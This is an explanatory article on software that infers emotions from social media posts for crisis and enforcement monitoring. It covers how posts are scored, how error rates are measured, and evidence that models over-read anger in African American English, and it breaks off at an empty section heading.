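# Emotion detection in social media monitoring: surveillance, dialect bias and harm to marginalised speakers

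## What emotion monitoring of social media is

Emotion monitoring of social media is the use of software to estimate what people feel from what they post online. An organisation gathers public posts about a topic, a place or a set of people, and a program gives each post a label such as "negative" or "angry". The organisation then treats the labels as a measure of public mood, or as information about each post's author. Relief agencies, health departments, police forces, immigration authorities, companies and university researchers all do this in some form. Monitoring is especially attractive in a crisis, because people post a great deal and officials have little time to read it.

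Emotion detection on social media belongs to affective computing, the design of computer systems that detect, interpret or simulate human emotion. The MIT engineer Rosalind Picard named the field and, in *Affective Computing* (1997), defined it as "computing that relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". The definition also covers wristbands that measure skin conductance and machines that act out emotions. In a 2010 article also titled *Affective Computing*, Picard dated the definition to 1995.

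### Sentiment, emotion and what a label refers to

Sentiment analysis rates a text as positive, neutral or negative, sometimes towards a named target such as a product or a politician. Emotion recognition labels a text with emotions such as anger, fear or joy. On the fourth day of a blackout, someone might post, "Still no power on our street. Thank God for the neighbours." A sentiment model gives this post a single rating, even though it expresses bitterness about the electricity company and warmth towards the neighbours. An emotion model might return anger, sadness, gratitude or several at once. Determining whether the writer supports the mayor's energy policy is a separate task called stance detection. An affect classifier is any model that outputs sentiment or emotion labels, whether it is a word list, a trained neural network or a prompted language model. Toxicity classifiers are closely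 related, but are trained to flag abusive or hateful text.

An emotion label on a tweet is easy to misunderstand because it could refer to several things. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) distinguishes four that a program might try to infer: what the writer felt, what the writer was trying to convey, what a reader would think the writer felt, and how emotional the wording is, regardless of whose emotion it describes. Mohammad notes that many systems measure only the emotional wording, even though their stated goal is something else.

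A model learns from posts that annotators have labelled as angry, sad and so on. The annotators usually did not write the posts, so they record how a post sounds to them. An anger score is therefore best understood as a guess at whether a certain group of readers would call the post angry. Mohammad says a machine can never infer someone's true emotional state, but he thinks a program can detect some small aspect of emotion well enough to be useful, just as machine translation is useful without any understanding of the text.

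Emotion recognition from faces or voices uses different evidence. According to *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* (Andalibi and Buss, 2020), Russian officials at the Sochi Winter Olympics used video analytics to identify agitated spectators by measuring vibrations in their facial muscles. Voice systems use pitch, loudness and rhythm. Mohammad sees little credible evidence that facial expressions reveal inner emotion, though some researchers dispute this. Mohammad sees a good deal more support for the idea that language does, but knows of no evidence that it reveals a substantial part of what a person is feeling.

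Text posts also lack the writer's facial expression and tone of voice, and often the surrounding conversation. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "You're a fool", which White readers may take as an insult but is often banter in African American communities.

### Who monitors, and in which crises

Relief agencies want to know where people are in distress and what they need. Health agencies want to know how frightened the public is and, as Mohammad points out, whether their messages are getting through during a pandemic. Police want early warning of disorder, and sometimes want to identify people who seem likely to cause it. Border and immigration agencies want to know whether a traveller or applicant poses a risk, and who is hostile to their officers. Researchers want to study mood, opinion and mental health in far more people than they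 could interview. Companies want to know how customers feel about their products, and some companies sell monitoring tools to the other organisations.

In this setting, "crisis" covers epidemics, disasters such as floods and earthquakes, and unrest ranging from peaceful protest to riots. It also covers enforcement campaigns, periods in which a government sharply increases arrests, raids or deportations against a group of people. These campaigns are emergencies for the people they target, who also go online for warnings and news of relatives. The agency scanning posts after an earthquake is usually trying to help the people who wrote them, but during an enforcement campaign those people may be angry at the agency itself.

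### From post to action

Whatever the purpose, the work runs through the same stages.

1. Collect posts. The organisation or its contractor gathers them by keyword, by place or by account. Choices made at this point decide whose words count at all. Dorn and colleagues began with 5.8 million geotagged tweets from Los Angeles County and had 2.7 million left after they dropped very short tweets and tweets with links.
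2. Score them. An affect classifier gives each post a label, or a number for the strength of each emotion.
3. Aggregate the scores, or attach them to a person. Averaged over a district or a day, they become a map or a trend line. Linked to an account, they become part of a file on someone.
4. Act. The agency sends water, rewrites a health message, moves officers to a square, questions a traveller, or does nothing.

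The reliability of the results and the consequences of errors depend heavily on whether the third stage describes a group or an individual. Mohammad argues that inferences about large groups tend to be more reliable because the system has more relevant data. It often has little data about any one individual, so it relies on patterns from other people and may attribute the majority's habits to someone from a minority. One misread post hardly changes an average of ten thousand, but it may lead an officer to open the file of the person who wrote it.

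### Counting the errors

Claims about the accuracy of emotion detection depend on a few measures that are easy to confuse. In an invented example, an agency collects 100 posts, and readers who know how the writers normally talk judge that 10 of them express anger.

| | Model reports anger | Model reports no anger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post expresses anger | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Post does not express anger | 18 | 72 | 90 |
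| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of non-angry posts that the model labels as angry (18 out of 90, or 20%). The false negative rate is the share of angry posts that the model misses (2 out of 10, also 20%). Precision is the share of posts labelled angry that really are angry (8 out of 26, or about 31%). The base rate is the share of all posts that are angry (10%).

In the table, 18 of the 26 flagged posts (69%) are wrongly flagged, although the false positive rate, the share of posts without anger that the model flags, is only 20%. This happens because anger has a low base rate. Posts without anger outnumber angry ones nine to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are angry posts. If 50 of the 100 posts were angry and the error rates stayed the same, the model would flag 40 angry posts and 10 others, and its precision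 would be 80%. Precision falls when the target is rarer. If 10 posts in 100,000 contain a real threat, a model with a false positive rate of only 1% will raise about 1,000 false alarms and find at most 10 threats.

Averaging does not remove the problem either. The model in the table reports anger in 26% of posts when the true figure is 10%. An agency that only wants to compare districts could still use the model if its error rates were the same everywhere, since angrier districts would still score higher. But the error rates may differ. Dorn and colleagues tested SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, on a labelled sample of their Los Angeles tweets. Its false positive rate for anger was 25% on General American English, the American variety without marked regional or ethnic features, and 60% on African American English.

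Two districts might each have 10 angry posts in 100, with the model missing two of the ten as before. If everyone in one district writes General American English, the model reports anger in about 30 posts. If everyone in the other writes African American English, it reports anger in 62. A map would show the second district as twice as angry as the first, although they differ only in dialect. Real districts mix varieties, so the gap would be smaller but in the same direction.

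### African American English

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular patterns of grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Everyone speaks at least one. The word does not imply low rank, and the line between a dialect and a language is mostly social and political. Speakers of different Chinese "dialects" often cannot understand each other, while speakers of Swedish and Norwegian generally can. The Linguistic Society of America made this comparison in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), after much of the press had ridiculed a California school board for deciding to take account of its African American students' speech when teaching them Standard English. The society resolved that the students' variety was "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties", and that calling it slang, lazy or broken English was incorrect and demeaning.

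Linguists have several names for the variety, including African American Vernacular English (AAVE), African American Language and Ebonics. Three of its features come up repeatedly in work on language software.

Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly. "Sue be singing", an example from APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on African American English, means that Sue usually sings. If Sue were singing right now, the speaker would say "Sue singing" or "Sue is singing". People who do not know this rule misuse "be". In *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, Pullum examines a newspaper column mocking the school board's decision, in which an imaginary cab driver says "What you be talkin' 'bout" about what someone is saying at that moment. A real speaker would normally leave out the "be".

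Copula absence is the omission of the copula, the verb "to be", where Standard English requires "is" or "are", as in "She a nurse". The omission follows rules. According to Pullum, speakers must keep the verb when it is in the past tense, stressed or negated, when it begins a clause, and after "I", as in "I'm all right" and "I was cool". Russian, Arabic and Hungarian have comparable rules.

With negative concord, a negative sentence uses "never" and "nothing" where Standard English has "ever" and "anything", as in "I ain't never seen nothin' like it." Pullum rejects the objection that two negatives make a positive. He points out that this sentence has three negatives, so by that logic it would still be negative, as intended, and that Italian uses negative concord even in its most respectable newspapers. Many working-class dialects in England use it too. According to ORAAL, a University of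 Oregon resource on African American Language, speakers can also carry the negation across several clauses, as in "I wasn't sure that nothing wasn't going to come up."

Not all Black Americans speak this variety. APiCS Online describes it as native to some African Americans and a second variety for others, who may use it only with people they are close to. ORAAL's *What is African American Language?* presents it as a continuum in which few speakers use every feature, some African Americans speak something closer to mainstream White English, and some people who are not African American use parts of it. William Raspberry, who wrote the column Pullum criticised, was African American. Many speakers also switch between varieties. Pullum describes two shop assistants who chat in the vernacular and change their grammar as soon as a white customer walks in.

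For this reason, Dorn and colleagues scored each tweet for dialect density, a measure of how many features of the dialect it contains, rather than sorting tweets by the author's race. Average scores were higher in neighbourhoods with more Black residents, with a strong correlation (0.68), but a tweet's score cannot establish its author's race. Errors on dialect-heavy posts are therefore linked to a way of writing, and how far they burden Black people depends on who writes that way and where.

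### Being read wrongly and being read at all

Emotion monitoring can harm people when a model misclassifies what they write. It may label a joke as a threat, or a frightened neighbourhood as hostile, and someone acts on the mistake. Better data and models can reduce this kind of harm. An organisation can also harm people by monitoring their feelings at all, and a more accurate model does not prevent this. Mohammad warns that harm will occur even when a system works "correctly", and lists the persecution of dissidents among its misuses. A model that reliably recognises anger in every dialect would make it easier for a government to find its critics.

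Andalibi and Buss interviewed 13 adult social media users in the United States and asked them to imagine a platform inferring their emotions from their posts. Most reacted badly, though four were not entirely uncomfortable. Some objected whatever the purpose, and one said, "Good or bad it's still an invasion of privacy." Others cared a great deal about the purpose. One participant didn't mind the inference itself but was very troubled by the thought of it reaching someone with direct power over them. The study cannot show how common any of these views are, because the sample was small and Andalibi and Buss recruited people who already posted about emotional events.

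A British survey by the researcher McStay gives a rough idea of public attitudes. About 51% of respondents were uncomfortable with emotion recognition in settings that included social media. Another 31% were comfortable if the data were anonymous and not linked to them, and only 8% were comfortable even when the inference was linked to them.

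## How a post becomes an emotion score

On the second night of a blackout, someone posts, "The power is out again and nobody is coming." Most readers would find the post bleak, but they might disagree about whether it is angry, sad or frightened. Monitoring software assigns it an emotion in a fraction of a second, and the result depends on choices the software's builders made beforehand.

### Collecting and cleaning the post

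The software can score only the posts it collects. A keyword search for "blackout" or "outage" misses this post, which contains neither word. A search for "power" finds it, along with many unrelated posts about politics and weightlifting. A search by place finds it only if the writer shared a location.

Next, a language identifier predicts the post's language by comparing its words and letter sequences with those typical of each language. Nine words of ordinary English are usually enough. Very short posts and posts that switch between English and Spanish are harder to classify, and an error can send a post to a model that wasn't trained on its language.

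Cleaning removes or replaces anything that might distort the score. Dorn and colleagues replaced usernames with a placeholder, turned emojis into text descriptions and dropped tweets of five tokens or fewer, a token being a word or part of one. They reasoned that such short tweets contain too little text to estimate emotion. The blackout post passes this filter. "Still no power" would fail it, though it is typical of what people post during a blackout.

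Converting emoji to words can also change what a post appears to express. Many people use one common emoji when they are laughing or exasperated, but its standard description is "loudly crying face", so the converted post contains the word "crying".

### Word lists

The simplest scorer is a list that links words to emotions. The NRC Emotion Lexicon, which Mohammad and Peter Turney built at the National Research Council of Canada, links English words to anger, fear, anticipation, trust, surprise, sadness, joy and disgust. A program looks up each word in the post and counts the links. One common way to turn the counts into a score for emotion *e* in post *i* is:

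p(e, i) = links from the words of post *i* to emotion *e* ÷ links from the words of post *i* to any emotion

*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), which analyses posts by people with disabilities, counts a word linked to several emotions towards each one. The collection's score for each emotion e is the average of p(e, i) over all posts i.

Suppose the list links "power" to trust and anger and has no entry for the other words in the blackout post. The post then scores 0.5 for trust and 0.5 for anger, both from a word that here means electricity. The phrase "nobody is coming" makes the sentence bleak, but none of its three words is bleak on its own. A plain word list ignores word order and negation, so "nobody is afraid" counts as fear. The advantage of a word list is that an analyst can see exactly which word produced a score.

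### Trained encoders and the threshold

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into numbers. It splits the post into tokens, represents each token as a long list of numbers, and repeatedly adjusts each list based on the others, so "power" gets different numbers in "power out again" than in "power of the presidency". A final layer combines these lists into one raw score, *z*, for each emotion. During training, the network scores thousands of labelled texts, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to bring the scores closer to the annotators' labels.

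SpanEmo, whose errors on anger the previous section described, puts the names of the emotions in front of the post and processes both together using an encoder called BERT. Another widely used model, roberta-go-emotions, was trained on GoEmotions, a set of about 58,000 Reddit comments that crowdworkers labelled with 27 emotions. These comments are short, averaging 13 words according to *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025).

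A post can express several emotions at once, so multi-label models usually convert each raw score separately, using the sigmoid function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a raw score of zero becomes 0.5. The blackout post might produce these invented values:

| Emotion | Raw score (z) | Sigmoid output (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.8 | 0.69 |
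| Anger | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Fear | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Surprise | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Disgust | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Joy | −4.0 | 0.02 |

Someone then has to choose a threshold, the lowest output that counts as the emotion being present. Changing the threshold can change the labels even when the post and the model stay the same. At 0.3, the post is labelled sad, angry and frightened, and a relief agency might want to know about the fear. At 0.5 it is labelled sad and angry, at 0.6 only sad, and at 0.7 it gets no emotion label.

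Projects use very different thresholds. *Multilingual Multi-Label Emotion Classification at Scale with Synthetic Data* (2026) uses 0.5 for its models, while Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present at 0.05 or above. At 0.05, the blackout post would be labelled with every emotion in the table except joy. A low threshold misses few emotional posts but produces many false positives, which probably helps explain why SpanEmo found 82% of the emotions in Dorn and colleagues' tweets while only 33% of its positive labels were correct. A higher threshold would lower SpanEmo's false positive rates for anger, though it might not close the gap between dialects.

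Systems that allow only one emotion per post use a different function, softmax, which makes the outputs add up to 1, so a larger share for one emotion leaves less for the others. If the only options were sadness, anger, fear and joy, the raw scores above would give sadness 0.54 and anger 0.30. The software would record "sadness" and omit the anger.

A sigmoid or softmax output also looks like a probability, but it often isn't a reliable one. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) reports the average gap between confidence and accuracy for two encoders. The gap was about 0.13 on test texts from the same dataset as the encoder's training texts, and 0.20 to 0.23 on texts from a different dataset. The encoders were much too confident. An agency that monitors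 a new disaster with an existing model is also applying it to texts from outside its training dataset.

### Prompted language models

A large language model needs no special training to label the emotions in a post. The user gives it the post and an instruction. Dorn and colleagues listed seven emotions in their instruction, with sub-types such as annoyance under anger. They asked the model for the emotions "intended by the author", each with a strength from 1 to 3, in a format that a program could read. Of the six wordings they tried, five gave results within 0.03 of the average on a scale from 0 to 1, and one was 0.08 worse. Giving the model worked examples, or having it reason step by step, made almost no difference.

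A system can also use the model's next-word probabilities instead of its written answer. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added the words "The emotion in this sentence is" to a text and recorded how likely the model was to continue with each of 135 emotion words. In a related test, they asked Llama 3.1 405B to name the emotion in short scenes, each written by another model to suggest one emotion. It chose the exact word 15.2% of the time and the right one of six broad groups 87.1% of the time. Broad labels such as "sadness" therefore deserve much more trust than specific ones such as "dejection", though both may be less reliable on real posts, which are messier than the test scenes.

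In autumn 2026 several companies began to offer "decision models", which take a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each answer. Piccolo and colleagues compared three of them with ordinary language models. OpenAI's version was as accurate as GPT-6 Luna, the language model it runs on, and about five times faster. Each of the commercial services cost about $20 per million posts, so even a small agency can now afford to label every public post about a disaster.

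The answers are not perfectly repeatable. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Luna the same questions a second time, it gave the same answer in 95.4% of cases, so nearly one label in twenty changed even though the post and instruction were identical. Small models can be far less stable. Qwen3.5-2B, which can run on modest hardware, chose the first emotion in the list about one time in three, when one time in four was expected.

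### Where the labels come from

Scorers that return emotion labels choose them from a predefined list. The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Robert Plutchik added trust and anticipation and arranged the eight in opposing pairs, such as joy and sadness. GoEmotions makes much finer distinctions, such as between annoyance and anger or disappointment and sadness. Other researchers replace categories with two scales, valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is).

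The choice of list affects which label the blackout post gets. None of the lists has a word for feeling abandoned. An annotator using Ekman's list might hesitate between anger and sadness, while the same annotator using GoEmotions could pick "disappointment" or "annoyance". Analysts often merge fine labels into broader ones afterwards, and in the scheme that Dorn and colleagues used, disappointment counts as sadness and annoyance as anger. A neighbourhood full of such posts could therefore look sad or angry depending on which of two mild words the annotators preferred.

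Most emotion labels come from someone other than the writer. Shu and colleagues list 14 earlier emotion datasets, and in 13 of them crowdworkers, experts or trained annotators labelled other people's words. For the remaining dataset, people described events in which they had felt one of seven emotions.

Annotators often disagree. On the Los Angeles tweets, pairs of annotators averaged 0.32 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more about joy and anger than about fear. Dataset builders usually want one answer per text, so they combine the judgements by a vote. Öhman and Koufakou (2026) observe in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* that most language-processing systems treat the outcome as "gold" and the variation between annotators as noise.

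The rule for combining annotators' ratings determines which emotions a post is labelled with. In *SemEval-2025 Task 11*, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) had annotators rate each emotion from 0 (absent) to 3 (high). They counted an emotion as present if at least two annotators rated it 1 or higher and the average rating was above 0.5.

| Ratings for fear | Average | Annotators who saw fear | Final label |
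|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 2 | Fear |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 2 | No fear |
| 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1 | No fear |

In the last row, one person saw intense fear, perhaps because they had lived through a long blackout themselves. The vote discards that reading, so a model trained on the result learns to treat posts like this one as showing no fear. Dorn and colleagues used a rule that would have kept it, because they required only one annotator to see strong emotion. They reasoned that a strong emotion may be visible only to people who share the writer's language or culture. However, this rule also lets in some careless judgements.

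### How well models match the annotators

Researchers usually report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of emotional posts that the model finds. It is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the previous section's 100-post example, the model had 31% precision and 80% recall for anger, so its F1 score for anger was 0.44. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all the emotions, giving rare emotions as much weight as common ones.

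Dorn and colleagues tested all three kinds of scorer on the same 875 tweets:

| Scorer | Type | Precision | Recall | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC Emotion Lexicon | Word list | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| SpanEmo | Encoder | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| roberta-go-emotions | Encoder | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Prompted model | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | Prompted model | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

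The researchers picked half of these tweets because they contained many features of African American English, so the figures may not hold for posts in general. The ranking is still informative. A small prompted model did hardly better than the word list, so using a large language model does not in itself guarantee quality.

The broadest recent comparison is SemEval-2025 Task 11, an open competition in which more than 200 teams made final submissions. It drew on *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of texts in 28 languages that fluent speakers labelled for emotion. The best macro-F1 scores were 0.93 for Hindi, 0.85 for Latin American Spanish and 0.82 for English, but only 0.39 for Swahili and 0.33 for Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. The most successful team combined the outputs of five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

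Scores from 2026 look similar, but the task was easier. Piccolo and colleagues tested models on ten social media datasets in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. Without any training on these datasets, GPT-6 Luna and the two best decision models averaged a macro-F1 of about 0.71. An encoder trained separately on each dataset averaged 0.72, but encoders trained on one dataset and tested on another fell to 0.55 or 0.60, depending on the encoder. A good prompted model is therefore the better choice for an agency with no labelled posts from its own emergency.

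These tests left out neutral texts and texts with mixed emotions, two of the hardest parts of real monitoring, so every text expressed exactly one of four emotions. During a blackout, many posts only report which streets have power, and the software first has to recognise that they express little or no emotion. The results also varied widely between datasets. On GoEmotions, the decision model Jev labelled 306 of 2,034 "joy" comments as anger. GoEmotions counts many mildly positive feelings as joy, so some of these errors may come from a difference between the annotators' definition of joy and the model's.

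Emotion classifiers need to be tested on real posts even if they score well on synthetic text. In *Multilingual Multi-Label Emotion Classification at Scale with Synthetic Data*, the best encoder had a micro-F1 (a score pooled over all decisions) of 0.87 on texts from the same synthetic source as its training data. When Piccolo and colleagues tested a public model trained on synthetic text in 23 languages, its macro-F1 on real posts was 0.53.

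### Whether strangers can tell what the writer felt

All of these benchmarks measure agreement with annotators, who may be wrong about what the writers felt. Several recent studies have checked this with the writers themselves.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared writers' emotion labels for their own posts with labels from other people and from language models. 123 social media users in the United States submitted 729 posts and labelled each with everything it expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Measured against the writers' labels, readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race had a macro-F1 of 0.32, and those who differed in at least two of these scored 0.28. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 scored 0.40, still far below the scores that models reach on benchmarks.

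The test is harsh because it has so many categories, and a reader who picks "joy" when the writer picked "excitement" gets no credit. Some mismatches were larger. One person introduced a pet dove with a smile and little else, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Reddit comments were difficult because readers saw them without the surrounding conversation. Some writers labelled their posts neutral although the wording sounded emotional, and the researchers suspected that some writers had chosen labels carelessly.

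Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, used only six emotions and still found a large gap between writers' and readers' labels. They collected 7,200 posts containing text and an image, and had the writers record both what they had felt about the event and what they had expressed in the post. Three readers then judged each of 1,440 posts. Single readers had a macro-F1 of 0.47 against the emotion the writer said the post expressed, and a majority vote of the three did little better, at 0.48.

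The readers agreed better with each other (0.57) than with the writers. The gap was large for joy, with agreement of 0.82 among readers and 0.58 between readers and writers. Readers often agreed on an answer that the writer would have rejected, even though agreement among annotators is the usual sign of a good dataset. A model trained on the writers' own labels reached 0.51, which suggests that better labels alone won't solve the problem. Often the post doesn't contain enough information. Readers did better when they had understood the event behind the post. This gives disaster monitoring an advantage, because the agency at least knows what the event is, such as a power outage.

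Both studies concerned the emotion expressed in a post, which the writer may have toned down or exaggerated. SemEval-2026 Task 2 came closer to measuring what writers felt. American service workers answered "How are you feeling?" in an essay or a list of words, and rated their own valence and arousal at the same time. The top-ranked system, described by Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026) in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, used GPT-5. Its estimates correlated at 0.67 with the writers' valence ratings and 0.55 with their arousal ratings, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. These correlations are useful, but the conditions were favourable because the writers were deliberately describing their feelings and the system had seen earlier entries by some of them. To predict how a person's feelings would change next, the team's best system used only the person's previous ratings,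 not the text.

Fine distinctions between emotions are even harder to detect. Shu and colleagues hid the emotion word in more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people had named their own emotion, then asked 14 language models to fill it in. People had used 251 different words, and the models seldom found the exact one, though some came close to the broader emotion.

These results suggest that text carries information about feeling, and that models now extract it about as well as human strangers do, and sometimes better. But neither models nor strangers can reliably identify what the writer of a particular post felt.

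### The dispute over basic emotions

A further difficulty arises if emotions such as anger and fear are not the same in everyone. Ekman argued that they are universal and that each has its own facial expression. In experiments in the 1960s and 1970s, he showed photographs of posed expressions to people in many countries, including the Fore of Papua New Guinea, who had had little contact with outsiders. Most people matched the faces to the emotions he expected.

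Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, disagrees. She argues that the brain constructs each emotion from bodily sensations, the situation and concepts people learn from their culture, so no single expression or bodily pattern marks anger. She and other critics also object to experiments in which people choose from a short list of emotion words, because the list suggests the answer. In *Perceptions of Emotion from Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron, Barrett and colleagues (2014) asked Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs of faces into piles without such a list, and the piles did not match the expected categories.

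The evidence partly supports both sides. Elfenbein and Ambady (2002) pooled many experiments in *On the Universality and Cultural Specificity of Emotion Recognition* and found that people recognised emotions across cultures more often than chance, but did better with members of their own group.

Most of this evidence concerns faces. Software developers took Ekman's list from that research and applied it to text, where there are no facial muscles to observe and writers can name or hide their feelings. The dispute affects what counts as an error. If Ekman is right, the label "fear" is correct or incorrect depending on whether the person in the blackout was afraid. On Barrett's view, two communities could sort the same post differently, and there may be no neutral standard for calling either of them wrong.

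### What a score can claim

Mohammad's ethics sheet says developers should specify which of the four things listed in the previous section their system estimates, which lets them state their claims without settling this dispute. A word list measures the wording, while an encoder trained on annotators' labels predicts what readers perceive. A language model can be asked about the writer's intentions, as in the instruction quoted above, but it still infers the answer from the text, and researchers usually check that answer against readers' labels.

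Mohammad also helped organise SemEval-2025 Task 11, which builds the distinction into its definition of the labels as "the emotion most people believe the speaker might have felt". Muhammad and colleagues warn that systems built on the data may be unreliable for individual texts and may fail on new kinds of material. They also forbid state actors to use the data in high-risk applications without the creators' explicit approval, but an agency can still buy or build a system that doesn't use their datasets.

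The best defence of emotion scoring accepts all this and gives up on the individual post. As the previous section noted, an agency that only compares groups of posts can tolerate wrong labels if its error rates stay constant. If it knows those rates, it can even correct for them. Let *q* be the share of posts that the model labels as angry, *r* its recall and *f* its false positive rate. The true share of angry posts is then:

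true share = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the 100-post example, the model labelled 26% of posts as angry, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. The formula gives (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10, which matches the true share of angry posts. That true share is based on readers' labels, so the result estimates the share of posts that sounded angry to those readers.

The correction is unreliable when anger is rare. Suppose the false positive rate has risen to 25% because people in a blackout use words that the model wrongly classifies as angry. If 26% of posts were still flagged, only about 2% of all posts would be angry, but an agency using the old error rate would still report 10%. To avoid this, the agency needs people to label a new random sample of posts from the blackout, large enough to estimate the new error rates precisely.

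## How emotion models read African American English

To correct a model's counts, an agency must know the model's error rates, and a single set of rates won't help if the model makes more mistakes with some writers than others. The most direct evidence of such a difference comes from Dorn and colleagues, who ran seven emotion models on tweets from Los Angeles. This is one study with a small labelled sample, so it helps to compare it with older research on toxicity classifiers and newer research on language models.

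### How the Los Angeles study worked

The 2.7 million tweets date from September 2010 to November 2014. To measure how much African American English each tweet contains, Dorn and colleagues used detectors for 15 features. Some detectors match spellings, such as "ain't", "aint" and "yeen". Others rely on grammar. "Done" followed by a verb marks a completed action, as in "she done left already", and a pronoun followed directly by an adjective suggests a missing copula. Each detector's score runs from 0 to 1, and a tweet's dialect density is the average:

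density = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₅) / 15

Dorn and colleagues counted a density of 0.07 or more as high. One feature at full strength contributes 1/15, or 0.067, so a tweet can reach the cutoff with little more than one clear feature. Fewer than 15% of the tweets reached the cutoff.

Two of the features involve profanity: the n-word in its reclaimed, friendly or neutral use, and "ass" as a kind of pronoun or intensifier, as in "I divorced his ass" for "I divorced him". Swear words can therefore help make a tweet count as dialect-dense, so comparing tweets by dialect partly means comparing tweets with and without swearing.

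Twelve people, including four of the researchers, shared the work of rating the 875 test tweets, about half of them dialect-dense, for seven emotions. Three of the twelve were African American speakers of the dialect, and only their ratings counted for the dialect-dense tweets. Dorn and colleagues call the resulting labels "silver" instead of "gold" because three people can't speak for a whole community.

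The previous section gave overall scores for five of the seven models. The other two were a small DeepSeek model, which scored worst, and Latimer, a version of GPT-4o mini that its developers trained further on folk tales, oral histories and grassroots publications. The word list, Llama and the DeepSeek model agreed with the annotators barely better than chance, so the comparison of error rates covers only the remaining four.

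### False anger and missed joy

All four models wrongly reported anger more than twice as often in dialect-dense tweets as in the rest.

| Model | Average false positive rate for anger | Rate on dialect-dense tweets ÷ rate on other tweets |
|---|---|---|
| SpanEmo | 37% | 2.3 |
| roberta-go-emotions | 15% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 2.8 |
| Latimer | 11% | 2.6 |

SpanEmo's rise from 25% to 60% means it labelled most of the non-angry dialect-dense tweets as angry. GPT-4o mini made far fewer mistakes, but they were even more concentrated in dialect-dense tweets. An agency that replaced SpanEmo with GPT-4o mini would wrongly flag fewer speakers of African American English, but those speakers would make up a larger share of the people it wrongly flagged.

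Disgust followed the same pattern, with ratios between 2.3 and 2.9 for the three models other than SpanEmo. By contrast, GPT-4o mini missed joy four times as often in dialect-dense tweets, Latimer 3.5 times and SpanEmo 1.8 times. GPT-4o mini's ratio may rest on a small number of tweets, because it missed only about 9% of joyful tweets on average. Together, these errors reproduce the stereotype of the angry Black person.

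Ordinary accuracy figures would not have shown any of this. Averaged over all the emotions, SpanEmo's precision was 0.33 on the full sample and 0.35 on the dialect-dense tweets, and GPT-4o mini's was 0.55 and 0.57. Averaging mixes emotions that a model over-reports with emotions that it under-reports. Precision also depends on how often an emotion actually occurs, so it can hold steady while the false positive rate rises. An agency that asks a vendor only for overall accuracy could miss the problem, even if it gets a separate figure for each dialect.

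Dorn and colleagues also ran the cheaper models on all 2.7 million tweets and compared the results with census figures. Predicted anger was higher in neighbourhoods with more Black residents (a median correlation of 0.27 across the models) and lower in those with more White residents (−0.51). Predicted joy was slightly lower in neighbourhoods with more Black residents (−0.10) and higher in those with more White residents (0.27).

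### How banter becomes anger

When someone replies to a friend's joke with "You're a fool", an annotator unfamiliar with the usage may mistake the banter for an insult and label it anger instead of joy. If most of the people labelling a training set make this mistake, the recorded label is "anger", and a model trained on it will repeat the error on new jokes.

Reclaimed words can have the same effect, because a slur is spelled the same whether a friend or a racist uses it. Exaggerating to entertain can also have this effect. Dorn and colleagues cite the linguist Arthur Spears, who describes how "Get out of bed" can become "Get your lazy behind out of bed". A reader who takes the second version literally finds contempt in what may be ordinary talk at home.

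To look for this effect, the researchers used regressions to estimate how strongly each dialect feature was associated with each annotator's or model's labels. The n-word had an average influence of 0.29 on the labels of out-group annotators, who don't speak the dialect, 0.20 on the models' labels and 0.17 on the in-group's. "Ass" had an influence of 0.21 for the out-group, 0.24 for the models and 0.17 for the in-group. The models agreed more with the out-group than with the in-group about joy, anger and disgust, but more with the in-group about love.

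These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. Dorn and colleagues didn't examine the labels used to train the models, so the first step in the explanation is an inference. The anger results also complicate it, because the in-group annotators marked more anger than the out-group in both kinds of tweets. The two groups seem to have found anger in different tweets, with profanity influencing the out-group more. Only disgust fits the simple account that outsiders see more negative emotion in dialect, since the out-group marked more of it in dialect-dense tweets.

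The dialect features also explain only part of the variation in anger labels: about 27% for SpanEmo, 17% for GPT-4o mini and 20% for the in-group annotators.

### Whether the labels created the gap

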